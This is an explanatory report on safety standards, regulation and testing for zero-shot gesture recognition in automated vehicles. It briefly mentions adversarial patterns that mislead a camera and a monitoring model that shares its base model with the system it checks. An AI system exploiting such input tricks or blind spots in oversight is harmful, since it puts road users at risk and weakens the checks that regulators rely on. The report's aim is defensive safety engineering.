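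ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and a higher rating requires stricter development. This approach suits the computer and the rule that holds the car better than it suits the recogniser, because a network can run exactly as its developers built it and still misread a gesture. The standard's main requirement on deliberate manipulation is that safety engineers keep in contact with the cybersecurity team.

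ISO 21448, from 2022, fills part of that gap. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the design or the sensors are not good enough for the situation. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the developer has to shrink both hazardous groups. An activity outside the training data starts in the unknown group, which makes this the most relevant standard for zero-shot recognition. The standard has an annex on machine learning (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*), but its scope excludes security threats.

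ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks. Engineers list what an attacker might want to alter, trace how the attacker could do it, and rate the risk by combining the harm with the feasibility of the attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access that an attacker needs. A printed pattern would rate as fairly easy on equipment and access, since it takes a printer and a public pavement, but harder on knowledge if the model is secret. The standard prescribes no particular defence and sets no perturbation budget for tests, so two companies could follow it and test against very different attackers.

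ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the document written specifically for AI in cars. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI system, and ISO describes it as setting out properties from which a developer can build a convincing argument. It has clauses on metrics and thresholds, design measures and data. It covers machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it does not give a method for handling an unseen class. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard, and ISO has had it marked for revision since 10 February 2026. According to Simkin, a related specification on automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, has an annex on both safety and cybersecurity for AI. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulators'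 working papers, lists that specification as a 2025 publication.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists at length what the case must either address or give a reason for omitting, including machine learning, unexpected objects and security, and it requires an independent assessment. A developer could use it to discover that a case has no section on gestures from people without authority, but it sets no pass mark, such as how many clips would be enough.

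AMLAS, a free method published by the University of York in 2021, covers the machine-learning part of the safety argument in stages. The developer defines the model's role in the vehicle, turns it into performance and robustness requirements, justifies the data, trains the model, verifies it on data withheld from the training team, and checks it again in the car. For an ordinary classifier, each stage produces evidence for the next. An unseen class has no training examples, so the developer cannot show that the data for it are relevant or complete, and cannot verify the model on that class unless somebody collects a test set. AMLAS makes these gaps easy to find but does not supply the missing evidence.

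### The law in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China and lets each country decide how to bring the regulation into its own law.

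| Rule | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Awaiting the end of an objection period in late January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026; has effect only through national law |
| EU type-approval rules for automated driving | In force since 2022; consolidated text of 24 March 2026 |
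| US federal standard for automated driving | None; voluntary guidance under revision |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Chinese standard GB 44721-2026 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |

The date for Regulation 185 comes from a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

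#### The United Nations and gestures

The draft global regulation sets broad duties. For example, the driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. According to Sidley, the regulation also requires a safety management system with internal and external audits, credible simulations, a description of the operational design domain, and stored data about the system's performance. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

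The guidance accompanying the regulation matters more than the regulation itself for how a car must respond to officers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal that the system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as orders to pull over, give way or not overtake. The proposal lists lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs and the message boards on police vehicles as channels for these instructions, but not hand signals. It also allows the manufacturer to rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. A company could therefore meet this guidance, as summarised, with a car that doesn't read gestures. The work items for the next phase of the rules, whose final drafts are due by January 2029, also include road safety agents.

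UN Regulation 155 requires a certified cybersecurity management system and an assessment of the threats to each type of vehicle. Its example threats mostly involve computers and communications, such as hacked servers, false messages and malicious updates. A poster that misleads a camera is different because the attacker never touches the car's electronics, and an approval authority could reasonably decide either way on whether the assessment must cover it. A company that leaves such attacks out takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

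A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the document's list of risks covers shifts in the data, insufficient test coverage and limited detection of failures, and that France wanted to keep "adversarial input manipulation" on the list. The document will describe risks and practices but impose no obligations, and the formal version is due in June 2027.

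#### The European Union

The EU has the most explicit law on adversarial examples, but it applies to cars only indirectly. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions inputs designed to make a model err. However, Article 2 exempts AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, under Article 109, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles.

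Those detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates the AI Act. A manufacturer therefore has to meet Article 15's requirements only to the extent that the Commission adds them to the vehicle rules. Until the Commission does so, Article 15 is a good indication of what an approval authority may soon want to see, and a careful company would specify the assumed attacker in its safety case now.

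#### The United States, Britain and China

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no such standard covers automated driving. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited views on the UN draft, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would extend the agency's authority. For now, federal regulators put pressure on manufacturers mainly after release, through investigations and recalls.

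Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and giving regulators false safety information can be a crime. The Act leaves the technical detail to later rules and does not itself set a test for gestures or adversarial inputs.

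China has gone furthest towards compulsory testing. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks under GB 44721-2026: a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, adds that safety management must continue after the vehicles are on the road. The unofficial list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) records six draft guidance documents of 10 November 2026, including one on information security for automotive AI and one on testing end-to-end systems. These would not be mandatory if adopted.

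The British, Chinese and UN texts all compare the car with a competent human driver, but that comparison is ambiguous for adversarial inputs. A person reading an officer's gesture would not notice a change of four brightness levels or act on it. A car misled by such a change does worse than a human in that scene, even if it has far fewer crashes overall. Draft UN guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison. The safety case for gestures should make the comparison scene by scene, because an average over all driving would hide the weakness.

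### When the recogniser changes

Adding an activity to a zero-shot recogniser takes only a line of text, but it can change how the car classifies gestures the developer didn't intend to affect. In the road worker example, "stop" has the highest score, 0.89, for the prediction (0.9, 0.6, 0.5). Suppose a developer adds "proceed slowly", described as a raised arm with the palm half turned and the forearm half sweeping, or (1, 0.5, 0.5). The new class scores 0.99, so the car now treats the unaltered picture as permission to move.

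Adding a class doesn't change the old classes' scores, but some clips that were assigned to an old class may now be assigned to the new one. If the company has stored the model's predictions for its labelled clips, it only needs to compute one extra score for each, which takes seconds. It cannot reuse the attack results, because an attacker now has another wrong answer to aim for. It also has to reset any threshold on the model's percentages, because the new class lowers the percentages of the old ones. With a scaling factor of 20, "stop" had a probability of 77% against "come forward" alone. A third class that also scored 0.83 would lower it to 62%, even though the picture and the top-scoring class are the same.

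Replacing the pretrained model changes every feature, so almost no earlier result carries over.

| Change | What the company can reuse | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Add or reword a class description | Stored predictions for labelled clips | Scores with the new text; attacks; thresholds; vehicle tests that involve similar gestures |
| Change the calibration offset | Stored scores | Final answers; attacks; vehicle tests near the boundary between seen and unseen classes |
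| Replace or retrain the pretrained model | Labelled clips, but none of the results | All recognition and attack tests; novelty detectors; a sample of all vehicle tests |
| Compress the model to fit the car | Labelled clips | The same as for a new model |
| Change a planning rule | Recognition results | Containment and vehicle tests |

Unlabelled recordings help a little. The new model can only be wrong on a clip if the old model was also wrong or the two disagree, so

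error of new model ≤ error of old model + rate of disagreement

If the old model misread at most 1% of stop signals and the two models disagree on 0.2% of them, the new one misreads at most 1.2%. But the company needs labels to know the old model's error rate, so the formula gives no limit for a gesture without labels. The company also has to measure disagreement on clips of the gesture itself. If officers' stop signals make up one clip in 1,000, two models that disagree on only 0.1% of all clips might disagree on every stop signal.

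The company could reuse the 15,600 labelled signals from the worked case to test later versions, since it can replay them in hours. But it should keep part of the set hidden from the developers and replace old recordings with new ones.

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a controlled process for software updates. A draft by the UN's AI group covers learning systems in more detail, and treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh verification and assessment. In October 2026, however, the Netherlands presented an "AI management system", in which regulators would audit how a company handles data, training and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one intended benefit is avoiding a new approval for each model update.

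If a company updates its model every month, approving each update would be slow, and the delay could keep a safer model off the road. But an audit of the company's process would have caught "proceed slowly" only if the process included the right test. An audit can reasonably replace approval only if the company commits in advance to a list like the one above and treats a change of text as a change to the recogniser.

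### Reporting and monitoring in service

Most legal duties to report begin with a visible event. Under the draft global regulation, manufacturers must monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. UN Regulation 155 requires a report on cybersecurity monitoring at least once a year. In the United States, manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of identifying a safety defect, and a 2021 order introduced crash reporting for automated vehicles. A car that misreads an officer and crosses an empty junction may trigger none of these duties, although it has made the error the safety case addresses.

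General safety indicators would probably miss it as well. The European Commission has tested measures that could warn of danger before a crash, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5. But that distance can't be measured at an empty junction, because there is no vehicle ahead.

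A company therefore needs indicators specific to gestures. It could count how often the car's interpretation changes while the officer's arm stays still, how often an officer has to repeat a signal, and how often cross traffic moves when the car has interpreted a gesture as permission to go. Later events in a recording often show what a gesture meant, so these checks supply some of the labels missing before release. People should also review a random sample of encounters where nothing seemed wrong, because indicators detect only the errors their designers expected.

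Waymo uses an AI system, the Critic, to search its recordings for poor driving. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a gesture, the same error may lead the car to respond wrongly and the Critic to approve the response. Waymo also uses automatic labelling to prepare data for retraining, which could turn such a mistake into a training example. For rare gestures, the human judgement in Waymo's release process is stronger evidence than the automated checks.

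Investigators of a suspected attack need the camera frames as well as the log of decisions, so that they can replay the scene without the suspicious pattern. The company should keep those frames for every case in which a gesture released the car. In China, guidance from the Supreme People's Court in September 2026 lets courts order companies to hand over complete event records when the courts need them to establish the cause of a crash.

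### How much authority zero-shot output should have

Designers disagree about whether a general model should ever be able to make a car move. On the cautious view, its output may only restrict what the car does. If it recognises an unfamiliar signal to stop, the car stops, even at a green light. If it recognises an unfamiliar signal to go, the car waits for a labelled signal, a remote worker or some other evidence. An attacker who fooled the model's zero-shot recognition could then delay the car but not send it into a junction.

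Waymo's statements of August 2026 support part of this view. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car on the road cannot just try again. Waymo found that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates, so it checks every planned path separately. That is weaker than a rule that general models may only restrict what the car does, and Waymo has not said that it follows such a rule. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

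Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on end-to-end networks, which they say are capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios. The argument for giving such a model authority is that fixed rules fail in scenes nobody foresaw. Waymo's recalls are good evidence for this. Its cars drove past school buses because of a rule about keeping out of other vehicles' way, and a car that had no rule for a rolling roadblock tried to overtake one. A general model might have interpreted both scenes correctly. In a paper for the UN working group, Japan credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and depending less on detailed maps, but also notes that it is hard to see how they decide, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

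The disagreement is partly about numbers. Let p be the chance that a reading of "come forward" is correct, w the harm from waiting when the car should have gone, and h the harm from going when it should have waited. Going does less expected harm if

p > h / (h + w)

If a wrongful entry is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless wait, p has to exceed 99.9%, and showing that would take about 3,000 correct readings in a row. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car and the ratio is only 20, p has to exceed about 95%, and about 60 would be enough. Supporters of general models are right that waiting can also do harm, and that a single rule for every scene doesn't account for this.

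However, they still need the readings, and nobody has them for an unseen gesture. The existing evidence is discouraging. In the *SafeGesture* test, GPT-4o named nearly every gesture correctly but chose the right response only about half the time. Newer models may do much better, but a company would have to show this for the model in its car. An end-to-end design makes this harder, because there may be no separate reading to score.

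The harm from going also depends on how fast the car goes. At 3 miles per hour a car can stop within about a metre, so a developer could let a general model creep forward while lidar checks for people and cross traffic, but not cross a junction at speed. The developer could test this by inserting misreadings, which requires no labels for the gesture. On present evidence, a safety case could support little more authority to move than this for a gesture with no labelled examples.
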